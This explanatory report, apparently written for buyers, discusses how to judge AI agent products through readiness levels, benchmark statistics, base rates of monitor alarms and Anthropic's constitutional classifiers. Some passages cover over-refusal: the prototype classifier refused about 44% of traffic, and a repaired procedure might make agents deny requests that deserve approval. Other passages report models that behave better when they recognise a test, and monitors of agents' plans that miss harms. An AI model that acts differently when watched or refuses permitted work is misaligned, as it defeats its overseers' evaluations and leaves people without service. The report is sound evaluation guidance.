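Suppose an approval gate has a policy engine at level 9, an approval screen at level 7 and a new fraud monitor at level 1, because its developer has tried it only on a few invented plans. The gate rates 1, its lowest component's level, not the average of 5.7. Averaging would let years of experience with the policy engine offset a monitor that nobody has properly tested, but a fraudulent payment that only the monitor could catch would still go through.

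If the vendor removes the monitor and claims only that the gate holds payments above a limit, the rest of the product rates 7 because the evidence now supports that claim, even though the code is no better than before.

The lowest readiness level among a system's parts is best read as an upper limit on the readiness of the whole, since two mature parts can still fail to work together. The builders of NIST's zero trust examples had this problem with commercial products. GAO describes a separate scale of *integration readiness levels* for such problems, but engineers have less experience with it.

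Lavin and colleagues call their approach "proven" and illustrate it with projects in fields such as medical imaging and particle physics. Such examples can show that teams can use the levels, but not that the levels improved their results. Lavin and colleagues also wrote the framework before AI agents were common, and assumed that a team develops its own model and tracks every version of the model and its data. A bank whose agent runs on another company's model may have no access to the model's versions or data.

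### Can an AI system lose its readiness overnight?

An aircraft part that passed its tests last week will probably behave the same way this week. Critics of readiness levels give three reasons to doubt that this is true of AI.

Readiness scales can fit AI poorly because the data a model meets in use can differ from the data it learned from. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025), a paper on military systems, argues that an AI model could reach level 7 and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a program that recognises targets well in clear weather may fail in fog. A single field demonstration might not expose this, because an AI model's failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate, whereas machines tend to fail in repeatable ways.

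AI outputs are also partly random. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next with no change to its code. An agent that fails one run in 20 has about a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row, so a short demonstration is weak evidence that it is reliable. The paper also cites an analysis of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8% of tests covered properties such as security, performance and resilience. Much of the evidence for level 6 concerns these properties.

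Finally, the model can change. If the supplier of the bank's agent releases a new version, the agent may phrase its plans differently, and a monitor tuned on the old phrasing may miss them. Browne and Bailey warn that retraining or gradual drift can make a system that was ready at deployment "un-ready" later.

These are good objections to treating a readiness level as permanent, which GAO doesn't do. The experts it consulted said a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on the technology. GAO also wants any technology reassessed when it moves to a new environment. Ratings can fall for hardware too. On a US environmental satellite programme, further testing by the contractor showed that one technology was less mature than its assessors had thought.

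An AI product's readiness level can drop faster than that of other technologies, and the drop is easier to miss. Treating a level as valid for a month is too long if the supplier can replace the model on any night. A level for an AI product therefore needs a date, a version and a description of the data, and it should lapse when any of them changes. Some parts of the product are less exposed to these changes. For example, a fixed rule that holds payments above 10,000 dollars works the same whichever model sends the request, provided that every request still passes through it.

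*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes a way to keep ratings current. Each agent gets a *readiness contract*, a list of conditions that software checks on a schedule and after every change. If an agent used in regular operations fails a condition, the software alerts an administrator and may restrict the agent until it passes again. For less important agents, it may only notify the owner. This would catch a bad update sooner than a yearly review would, but only if the contract includes a check for whatever the update broke.

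Browne and Bailey would keep staged levels but add five criteria: alignment with commanders' intentions, justified confidence from testing, governance, data readiness and human readiness. A system would have to meet a minimum standard for each. They concede that alignment is hard to measure and partly a matter of judgement, so assessors could disagree about whether a system had passed.

### Ten theses and four sets of grades

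Vasquez and colleagues tried to make such judgements more consistent by handing them to a panel of language models. Their classifier, RAIL, reads a description of an AI project and grades it from 1 to 9. One model finds the most realistic setting in which the project has worked. Six others each look for one kind of weakness, such as poor data or an unclear legal right to use it. Ordinary code then combines their answers:

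*level* = min(*ℓ*, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, *ρ*)

Here *ℓ* is the level the test setting supports. Each *c* is a cap of 9, 6 or 4, where 9 means the model found no weakness. *ρ* is 7 if a project in a regulated field doesn't mention certification, and 9 otherwise. A live pilot of the approval gate might support level 7. But if the vendor admitted in its description that nobody knew whether the bank could legally use the data, the gate would be rated 4. A final model reviews the result and can lower it but not raise it.

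The rules also address some common kinds of overclaiming. Plans don't raise a product's level, and a product doesn't get an established model's level just by including that model. If a developer claims broad abilities but has tested only a narrow one, the product's level depends on the evidence for the broad claim. Level 9 requires both sustained use and monitoring for changes in data and performance.

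Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institution. They used the same language model to grade the theses with four methods. The average grade was 4.7 with the original TRL scale, 6.2 with a European adaptation for AI, 4.7 with their own scale in a single prompt, and 4.5 with their own scale and the full panel. A thesis on detecting tomatoes received 4, 7, 5 and 4, in the same order, so how close it seemed to real use depended heavily on the instructions.

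The researchers consider the 6.2 inflated, because student projects rarely come close to deployment. They cite a thesis that the model graded level 7, although its real-world trial involved a single object. RAIL gave lower, more cautious grades than the European method, but the researchers had no grades from human experts to compare with, so the test can't establish which method was most accurate. The test also used one model, with one random seed, and a different model had already summarised the experiments in each thesis.

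RAIL also has a weakness that would matter more with vendors than with students. It caps a grade only if the text reveals a problem, and treats missing information as neutral. The tomato thesis dropped from 5 to 4 because its author disclosed that the real validation data had an uneven mix of classes. The thesis would have kept its 5 if the author had left this out. A vendor that knew about this rule could get a higher grade by not disclosing such problems.

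### Is the organisation ready?

All these scales mainly grade the technology, while *operational readiness* concerns the organisation that will run it. A bank that lacks trained staff, a fallback, an incident plan or someone with the authority to stop the system isn't ready for an approval gate, even if the gate itself is at level 9.

In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), who work at the Philippine education department's AI research centre, describe two AI projects that ran into such problems in a large national school system. One project estimates young children's body measurements from photographs so that schools can refer some of them for further checks. The team collected data and built an early model within two months. Extending data collection to more schools took over six months more, because the team had to negotiate access with many sites and fit around the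 school calendar. The system has reached about a dozen schools, and its wider use depends partly on having qualified people to see the children it flags.

The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of early learning difficulties. Before allowing wider use, internal reviewers asked for limits on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigmatising labels, formal referral routes and a plan for changes of leadership. These measures would not make the model more accurate, but without them even an accurate score might fail to help a child or might cause harm.

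Legara and colleagues use these cases to derive five areas to check: approvals and daily workflow, data, human oversight, funding after the pilot, and the legal basis. They don't combine the five into a score. An institution may be ready for internal testing or a limited pilot but not for full deployment. A missing legal basis may stop a project, while a shortage of trained operators would only keep it small. They present the five areas as a practical guide and say that two cases from one country don't validate it.

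They also describe both projects as technically viable and blame institutional obstacles for the delays. But the photograph system had a technical problem too. The team held it back partly because its training data came from too narrow a range of schools. Slow approvals had kept other schools out of the data, so nobody could yet trust the model in those schools.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) offers a more formal checklist for AI agents. It scores an agent out of 100 in each of four areas: governance, behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and other context, and compliance. The governance score covers ownership, permitted scope, approval, monitoring, incident response, rollback to an earlier version, retention of evidence, and control over the agent's whole lifecycle. By default, the overall index is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together,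 so an agent with 95 in three areas and 20 in governance gets about 64, whereas an ordinary average would give it 76.

A score of 64 might still look respectable, so Bousetouane adds rules that block release whatever the total, for example when a governance problem remains unresolved. Missing evidence in any of the four areas also blocks release until someone supplies it. For a buyer, this rule is safer than RAIL's, which treats missing evidence as neutral. It can be excessive for an early prototype, whose developer has no reason yet to write an incident plan.

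Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai and tested the index with the ProofAgent software that calculates it. The study compared healthcare and finance agents at three levels of capability and two levels of context quality, and checked whether agents with lower scores failed more often on test scenarios that the scoring had not used. The results are relevant evidence about the agents' behaviour, but they can't show whether a named owner or a rollback plan reduces harm, because no organisation had to handle a real incident in the study.

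A bank can get some of that evidence from a drill. It could switch off the gate without warning on a busy afternoon, then record how long staff take to notice, who decides what to do, and how many payments they can process by hand before closing time. The result will also go out of date. If the two people who know the manual procedure leave, the bank is no longer ready to run the gate, even though its software hasn't changed.

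## What does a test of a prototype show?

Suppose a vendor reports that a prototype of its approval gate held 98 of 100 risky payments in a test. How much a bank can learn from this result depends on what the vendor decided before the test: how to define success, what to compare the gate with, where to get the payments, what else to measure, and which parts of the product to switch on.

Testers should state in advance which outcome they will judge a product by, because if they choose afterwards, they can pick whichever result looks best. If they test a useless product on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside testers to settle the purpose of a test and define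 what it measures before they run it (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

The test also needs a baseline, meaning the same payments without the gate. The bank's accounting software may already reject duplicate invoices, and the gate shouldn't get credit for those. The choice of baseline can determine whether a product seems useful. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, tested a tool that writes test scenarios for agents from a formal description of an industry's rules. Its scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, against 33.1% for a common method that builds scenarios around invented users. Its lead over asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when a study makes several, so a company that already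 asks a chatbot for test cases has little reason yet to switch.

Realistic cases matter because products often fail on details that a tester wouldn't think to invent. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank in *shadow mode*, where it processes real cases but its decisions have no effect. It missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese ones. A test set of American names would not have exposed this. Tests of agents should also use complete tasks. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, point out that an agent's failures often come from the way its planning, memory, tools and users interact, so separate tests of each part can miss them.

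A gate that holds every payment will stop all the risky ones, so the vendor also has to report how many harmless payments the gate held. If the prototype held 3 of 100 harmless payments, the bank can start to estimate the delay and extra work, although the share of false alarms among held payments will depend on how rare risky payments are at that bank. The size of the failures also matters, because the two risky payments that got through could each be a 50-dollar invoice or a two-million-dollar transfer. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same objection to accuracy scores for agents, which count a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each.

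Finally, the vendor should record which safeguards were on during the test. The agent's language model has its own safeguards, which might have blocked 60 of the 98 fraudulent payments before they reached the gate. The International Network asks testers to document whether such safeguards were on and why, along with the model's version, provider and all settings. It also asks them to keep the cases they use to adjust a system separate from those they use for the final score, and calls mixing them one of the most common and consequential mistakes. If a vendor rewrites its rules until the gate holds all 100 test payments, the result doesn't show how well the gate would handle other payments.

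### One governance procedure and 75 healthcare tasks

In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) report a trial in enough detail to show how much these choices affect a result. They combined 321 sources into a framework for governing teams of AI agents that set their own goals. They then condensed part of it into an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters (one or two pages) and placed it before an agent's instructions.

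The tasks came from CHI-Bench, a simulation of healthcare administration with 25 tasks in each of three domains. In prior authorization, a clinic asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. In utilization management, the insurer reviews such requests. In care management, staff contact patients and plan support for them. The agent had 87 tools, 20 simulated apps and a handbook of 1,290 documents. It passed a task only if the outcome satisfied every required check.

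The table gives the share of tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model passed. In the last two columns, a specification written for each case replaced the general procedure as the main guidance.

| Domain | No procedure | General procedure | Case specification, one attempt | Case specification, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 24% | 40% | 68% | 84% |
| Utilization management | 8% | 16% | 39% | 44% |
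| Care management | 40% | 56% | 40% | Not reported |

The care management row is the least reliable. A fault in the patient simulator ruined the researchers' own baseline, so they took the 40% from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The runs with the case specification also used a different simulated patient from the runs with the general procedure.

On other models, the general procedure sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. With it, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7-code each rose from 3 to 8 passes out of 25 on prior authorization, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol passed 7 with or without it. On utilization management, Gemini did worse on 13 tasks and better on 5, and its average partial credit fell by 0.248 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kimi's fell by 0.188 on care management. A company that read only the prior authorization results for Opus, Gemini and Kimi could adopt the procedure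 everywhere and make some of its agents worse.

A weaker model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, passed 2 of 20 tasks unaided and 1 of 20 with the full procedure. It passed 4 of 20 when Johnson and Naimi instead added one sentence telling it to re-read everything it wrote to a record and confirm that the change had been saved. That is double the unaided score, but a difference of only two tasks. Their statistical test on the partial scores gave a p-value of about 0.75, so chance could easily explain the improvement. It is still plausible that the added sentence helps, because the weaker models' most common failure was to take an action and never check that it had worked.

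Johnson and Naimi explain the pattern by *spare capacity*. A model has to keep track of a long procedure while it does the task, and a weak model has little capacity for both. But GPT-5.6-sol, a strong model, gained almost nothing, and Anthropic's Fable 5 fell from 20% to 16% on prior authorization. Johnson and Naimi attribute the remaining failures to poor judgement by particular models. That may be right, but if a second explanation can account for the exceptions, these results can't really test the first. They propose testing it by varying a model's size or effort directly.

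### How the score reached 84%

The case specification lists what a finished piece of work must contain. Johnson and Naimi built it from each case's own policy and from published standards, never from the hidden answer key. But they revised it after seeing which of the 25 prior authorization tasks the agent had failed. They learned from the failed checks, without opening the answer key, that the benchmark gives credit for the billing and diagnosis codes a doctor wrote in the patient's chart, even where a coding specialist might choose others.

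They then froze the specification and ran each task once more, and the agent passed 17 of 25 (68%). They call this run "held-out", although it used the same tasks they had used to improve the specification. A newer model, Opus 5, later passed 72% of the same tasks. To find out how the specification would do on an unfamiliar case, someone has to write specifications for new cases and test them without revisions. Johnson and Naimi agree that this would be the stronger test.

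They did try to separate general governance from tuning. When they removed the case facts and left only general advice on making decisions, the agent passed 12 of 25 tasks, or 48%. They conclude that most of the gain would carry over to other tasks, partly because the 95% interval around 48% starts at 30%, above the baseline of 24%. That comparison treats the baseline as exact, but the baseline's own interval runs up to 43%. Their conclusion could well be true, but 25 tasks are too few to establish it.

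The 84% comes from running each task five times and having a selector, which also had no access to the answer key, choose among the results. This is a legitimate way to run an agent if five attempts are practical for the user. But Johnson and Naimi report no best-of-five figure for the agent without the specification, so the fair comparison is 68% against 24%. Comparing 84% with 24% credits the specification with the benefit of four extra attempts.

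### What the trial left out

The trial of the general procedure tested 8 of the framework's 26 components fully and 4 in part, all as text in the agent's instructions. It didn't test the audit ledger, the policy rules that software enforces, or the gates that wait for a person's approval. Johnson and Naimi have since built much of this as working software, but the benchmark scores don't measure it. An agent can ignore written instructions, but not a payment system that blocks a payment. So the trial's results, both good and disappointing, aren't evidence for or against real approval gates.

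The trial also measured task success, which isn't the same as harm avoided. An agent could fail a task by entering a slightly wrong code or by wrongly refusing a patient's scan, and each would count as one failure. A governance procedure might therefore raise the pass rate by fixing many clerical errors while leaving dangerous errors in place, or lower it while preventing the few mistakes that matter most. Johnson and Naimi don't claim to have measured harm avoided, but a vendor quoting their title might claim that they did.

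One of Johnson and Naimi's repairs shows why a test should also report whether agents still do their useful work. Some models submitted requests they should have held back, because a tool recommended submitting them and the procedure called for driving each case to completion. Johnson and Naimi rewrote that part of the procedure so that denying, waiting and escalating also counted as complete outcomes, and the score on the task that had been hardest to fix rose from 0 to 1. They hadn't yet checked whether the new wording makes agents deny requests that deserve approval. If it does, the repair harms the patients who need those approvals.

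### How much can 25 tasks show?

An agent that passes 10 of 25 tasks has a pass rate of 40% on that occasion, but its underlying rate could be a good deal higher or lower. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values, calculated by a method whose ranges include the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Johnson and Naimi use the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p* in *n* tasks, its two ends are

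(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 25, this gives 23% to 59%. The same pass rate on 100 tasks would give 31% to 50%, and on 400 tasks 35% to 45%. Halving the width takes about four times as many tasks, which is why small benchmarks are so common and so hard to interpret.

The interval for the baseline, 12% to 43%, overlaps the one for the procedure. This doesn't prove that the procedure had no effect, because the agent attempted the same 25 tasks both times, so the comparison depends on how many results changed. The agent passed a net four more tasks with the procedure. Even if exactly four results changed and all four improved, luck alone would produce that outcome one time in 16. A second pair of runs showed the same gain of four tasks, although the pass rate with the procedure was 32%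 that time. Together the runs are fair evidence that the procedure helps Opus 4.8 on these tasks, but much weaker evidence of how large the gain would be on other people's tasks.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it allows for chance in which questions were included in the set. Running the same 25 tasks a hundred times would measure the agent's performance on those tasks almost exactly, but it would not remove the uncertainty about the next clinic's cases, which is usually what a buyer cares about.

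Repeated runs are still worth paying for because they show whether an agent's failures follow a pattern. The Princeton University researchers, who ran agents five times on each task, point out that two agents with the same score can fail differently. One might always fail the same tasks, while the other fails different tasks each time. A bank could send the first agent's known problem cases to a person, but it couldn't do this with the second. A single run wouldn't show which kind of agent the bank had.

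### The rule of three

Vendors of safety products often report no failures at all, which makes the ordinary interval less convenient and a simpler rule available. If a product fails at rate *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

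Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a result called the *rule of three*.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |

The last row applies to the 5,000 clean trials of Tallam's delegation code. The rule also gives the number of trials needed to support a claim. A vendor that claims a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean trials. A demonstration with 50 clean trials is compatible with a failure rate as high as 6%. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the same claim needs about 4,700 trials. If the vendor repairs the fault, it has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

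The trials have to be independent. If someone generates 5,000 payment requests by changing the supplier's name in five templates, the test is closer to five trials than 5,000, and the true bound could be far above 0.06%.

The trials also have to resemble the cases that the claim is about. Suppose the gate misses one unusual way of splitting an invoice, and only one ordinary payment in a million is split that way. A random sample of 5,000 payments will almost certainly show no failures, and the bound of 0.06% will be correct for ordinary payments. But a fraudster who discovers the trick will use it every time, and the gate will never catch it. As with the deletions from Tallam's log, random trials can't measure this risk. A record of what skilled attackers tried, how long they had and what they knew about the gate is better evidence, though it covers only the attacks they thought of. OpenAI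 added a similar warning to its alignment results when it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September 2026, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Does a benchmark measure what it is named after?

If a benchmark called "payment fraud" consisted of invoices from suppliers with absurd names, a gate could score 100% by spotting the names. Researchers would say this benchmark has low *construct validity*, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the benchmark is meant to measure.

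In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Nearly half of the articles that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition. Contested definitions were a particular problem for alignment benchmarks, which often target qualities such as "harmlessness".

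The review covers articles up to 2024, and newer benchmarks may be better. Its percentages are somewhat rough, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately well. A benchmark without published evidence of validity might still be good, but a buyer can't assume so from its name.

Bean and colleagues give an example from mathematics. Exams taken without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on one wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, where language models struggle. The problem comes from using an exam designed for students to test a model.

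Chance affects scores on CHI-Bench's care management tasks, because the simulated patient sometimes agrees to take part and sometimes refuses, and the rest of the task depends on the answer. After one round of revisions to the case specification, the score rose from 40% to 52%, but Johnson and Naimi discarded the improvement when they found that it mostly moved passes from some tasks to others, and that in one apparent success the patient had happened to consent. If they had looked only at the total, they would have reported a governance effect that was partly due to whether the simulated patient consented.

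*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) proposes starting from the claim and asking whether it concerns something a tester can measure directly or an abstract quality. The test log is almost enough to support "The gate held 98 of these 100 payments", but "The gate makes agents safe" also needs an argument that connects those payments to safety, and most of the effort goes into making that argument.

NIST is moving in the same direction, though so far mostly in drafts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which NIST released as a draft in January, covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST acknowledged that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. The International Network's guide builds on that draft. In August, NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing an assessment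 around one organisation's goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) As Corporate Compliance Insights describes it, an organisation states its objectives before deciding what to measure and how. For the approval gate, the bank would decide which losses worry it before looking at the vendor's scores.

Another threat to validity is that the test questions may have been in a model's training data. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation programme addresses this by testing models on data their developers can't see (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme begins with image analysis, so it won't help someone buying an approval gate soon. A bank can do something similar by withholding a few hundred of its own past payments from every vendor and testing products on them.

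### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which weakens the test as evidence. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's researchers found some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025) reports that the model showed it suspected a test in about 13% of one set of trials. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that suspicion, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. The model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained only part of its good results. Asking a model whether it suspects a test doesn't solve the problem, because a model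 can be aware without mentioning it, as the International Network warns.

How much this matters depends on the product. It makes no difference to a fixed payment limit, but it makes a monitor that reads the agent's plans harder to judge. If the agent behaves unusually well, the monitor has nothing to catch, and the bank can't tell a good monitor from a useless one. The bank could write some fraudulent plans and feed them to the monitor. That would show whether the monitor recognises those plans, but not how often the agent would produce fraudulent plans in ordinary work, or whether they would resemble the bank's.

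## What evidence shows that a system works in production?

Live use removes one weakness of laboratory tests, because the payments, the approvers and the fraudsters are all real. But nobody has a complete list of which live payments are fraudulent. A vendor that writes 100 fraudulent payments for a test knows which ones its approval gate should hold. In a bank's live traffic, a fraudulent payment that gets past the gate looks like an honest one until somebody complains, and some fraud is never reported.

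A claim that a system works in production therefore needs more detail than a test score provides. The table lists eight things it should include, with invented details for one bank.

| What to state | Example | Why a buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Gate 2.3, with the rules as of 4 January | An update can change the results |
| Setting | Supplier payments at one bank, requested by one AI agent | Refunds, or a hospital's purchases, may go differently |
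| Period | January to June 2026 | These months leave out the year-end rush |
| Cases handled | 412,000 payments, of which the gate held 6,180 | Rare failures need many cases to appear |
| Outcome measured | Payments over the limit that left without approval: none | "Performed well" could mean almost anything |
| Who measured it | The bank's internal auditors | The vendor has a reason to prefer flattering figures |
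| How they looked for misses | They matched every ledger entry to the approval log | "None found" may mean that nobody looked |
| What happened when it failed | It stopped for 40 minutes on 12 March, and payments waited | A gate that releases payments when it crashes is much more dangerous |

Large numbers can hide gaps in such a list. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models and reported three security incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked which period, models and types of test the runs covered, and whether the company could affirm there were no other incidents. Without those answers, an outsider can't tell how much of Anthropic's testing the 141,006 runs represent.

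Who measured a result matters most when outsiders can't check it themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from AI, had access to non-public material when it examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company hadn't adequately supported that claim. The risk may still have been very low, but the review gave readers a reason not to take Anthropic's word for it.

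### Customers, logos and uptime

Vendors often answer questions about production with a customer count, company logos and an uptime figure. These are evidence of adoption. A logo may mean that one team tried the product for a month. Uptime measures whether the software responded, so a gate that instantly approves every payment can have perfect uptime. An uptime of 99.9% still allows about 4.4 hours of downtime in six months, which is harmless if payments wait until the gate is back but could be disastrous if they go through unchecked.

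Counts of actions taken are similarly limited as evidence. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, which shows that it enforces its rules on a large scale. But the figure doesn't show how many other accounts broke the rules, or how many banned users had done nothing wrong. If the count doubled next year, the cause could be more abuse, better detection or stricter rules.

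Long use can make people trust a product more than they should. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this *calibration debt*. Every uneventful day raises users' reliance on a system, while its severe failures may be too rare to correct that reliance. They also argue that many serious failures are quiet and look like ordinary work, so safety needs measuring over time. Their perspective paper doesn't estimate how common such failures are. Still, it is easy to imagine staff trusting the gate too much at a bank where it has run for two years and nobody has checked a released payment since the first month.

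### Why 99% of a good monitor's alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of an agent's harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000,000 actions are harmful, the monitor catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are correct.

In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are harmful (the *base rate*), *s* the share of harmful actions the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless actions it flags, then

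share of alarms that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same monitor can look excellent or hopeless depending on *b*.

| Harmful actions per million | Alarms | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,094 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 10,940 | 950 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 19,400 | 9,500 | 49% |
| 500,000 | 480,000 | 475,000 | 99% |

The last row resembles a typical laboratory test, in which half the cases are harmful. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99% of its monitor's alarms were correct in such a test, even if 99% of the alarms a customer gets from the same software are wrong.

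Whether 0.9% is good enough depends on how much staff time the alarms take and how much harm they prevent. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, staff spend about 336 hours checking them all, or three and a half hours for every harmful action they stop. That time is well spent if the action would have lost the bank a million dollars, but not if it would have lost $50. The estimate also assumes that staff keep reading carefully after a hundred false alarms in a row, which they may not.

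An operator can also learn very little about whether the monitor works from the number of alarms. If the monitor stopped catching harmful actions altogether, alarms per million actions would fall only from about 10,094 to about 9,999. The number of false alarms would vary by about 100 from one million actions to the next by chance, so an operator watching the total would probably not notice the drop.

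A low count of flagged actions can mean that the agent is doing little harm, that the monitor is missing the harm, or that somebody forgot to connect the monitor to part of the traffic. To tell which, evaluators have to check actions that the monitor didn't flag.

### Looking for misses

People can look for missed harms by reading a random sample of the unflagged actions, but the sample has to be very large when misses are rare. In the example, the monitor left 989,906 actions unflagged, including five harmful ones. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of them has only about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. If the reviewer finds none, the rule of three puts the miss rate below 0.03% of unflagged actions. That still allows up to 297 missed harms, so the monitor's true catch rate could be as low as 24%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the reviewer would have to read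 about 45% of the unflagged actions.

Random sampling works much better for common problems, such as approvals with no recorded reason, than for rare ones. For rare problems, a bank can plant known fraudulent requests in the live queue and block the payments at a later step. This measures the catch rate directly, but only for the kinds of fraud the bank thought to plant. The bank can also rerun old traffic through a slower and more expensive monitor, since no customer is waiting for the result. Anthropic similarly backs its real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that look for attempts to get around the safeguards. However, two monitors built from similar data may miss the same things.

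### Shadow runs, staged rollouts and controlled comparisons

Before a product's decisions take effect, a shadow run like the one at the Vietnamese bank is a good way to measure how many alarms the product would raise. The bank can also follow each payment the gate would have held and find out whether it was legitimate, which is harder once the gate is stopping payments. However, a shadow run can't establish that the gate reduces losses, because approvers never receive a request and fraudsters never get a refusal that makes them change their methods.

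A staged rollout gives the product real power over a small share of cases, then expands it if the results stay within limits the bank set in advance. This mainly reduces the damage from crashes, delays and bad integrations, and is less useful for rare harms. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a first stage that covers 10,000 of the million actions will include about one harmful action. The choice of where to start can also distort the results, because the office that volunteers first is often the best run.

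Showing that the gate lowers losses still requires a controlled comparison, such as giving the gate to a random half of the payment teams, and enough losses to compare. If a bank normally loses ten payments a year to fraud, about five would come from each half. Even if the gate prevented half of the losses in its group, the difference would be only two or three payments, which could easily be due to chance. Fraudsters might also move to the teams without the gate, which would make the gate look more effective than it is.

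A bank could reasonably use these methods in turn, starting with a shadow run to set the limits, then a staged rollout to find what breaks, and then a comparison if it wants to claim lower losses. It has to keep sampling for as long as the gate runs.

### Constitutional classifiers, from 44% to 0.05%

Anthropic has published figures from several stages of developing its *constitutional classifiers*. These are AI models that check conversations with Claude, the company's main model, and stop replies that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and restrict. Anthropic uses these rules to generate training examples for the classifiers.

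The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had deliberately put protection ahead of convenience, and they describe the refusal rate as impractically high. An improved version with rules for the same range of weapons refused about 1.74%. Another, with rules for chemical weapons only, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The narrower rules may account for part of the difference in refusals between the two improved versions.

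Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations sampled from real traffic. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would have met more extra refusals than the average suggests.

Anthropic switched on safeguards of this kind for its relevant models in May 2025. The next figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compares four versions and reports their compute use relative to the first.

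| Version | Computing cost | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the user's request and the reply | 100% | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap check, then a better one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version saves money by reusing calculations that Claude makes anyway. A simple *probe* reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The system uses the two scores together to determine whether to flag the exchange. Out of a million exchanges, roughly 55,000 would go to the classifier and 500 would be flagged. The probe can raise false alarms often because most of them use only a little extra computing and never reach the user.

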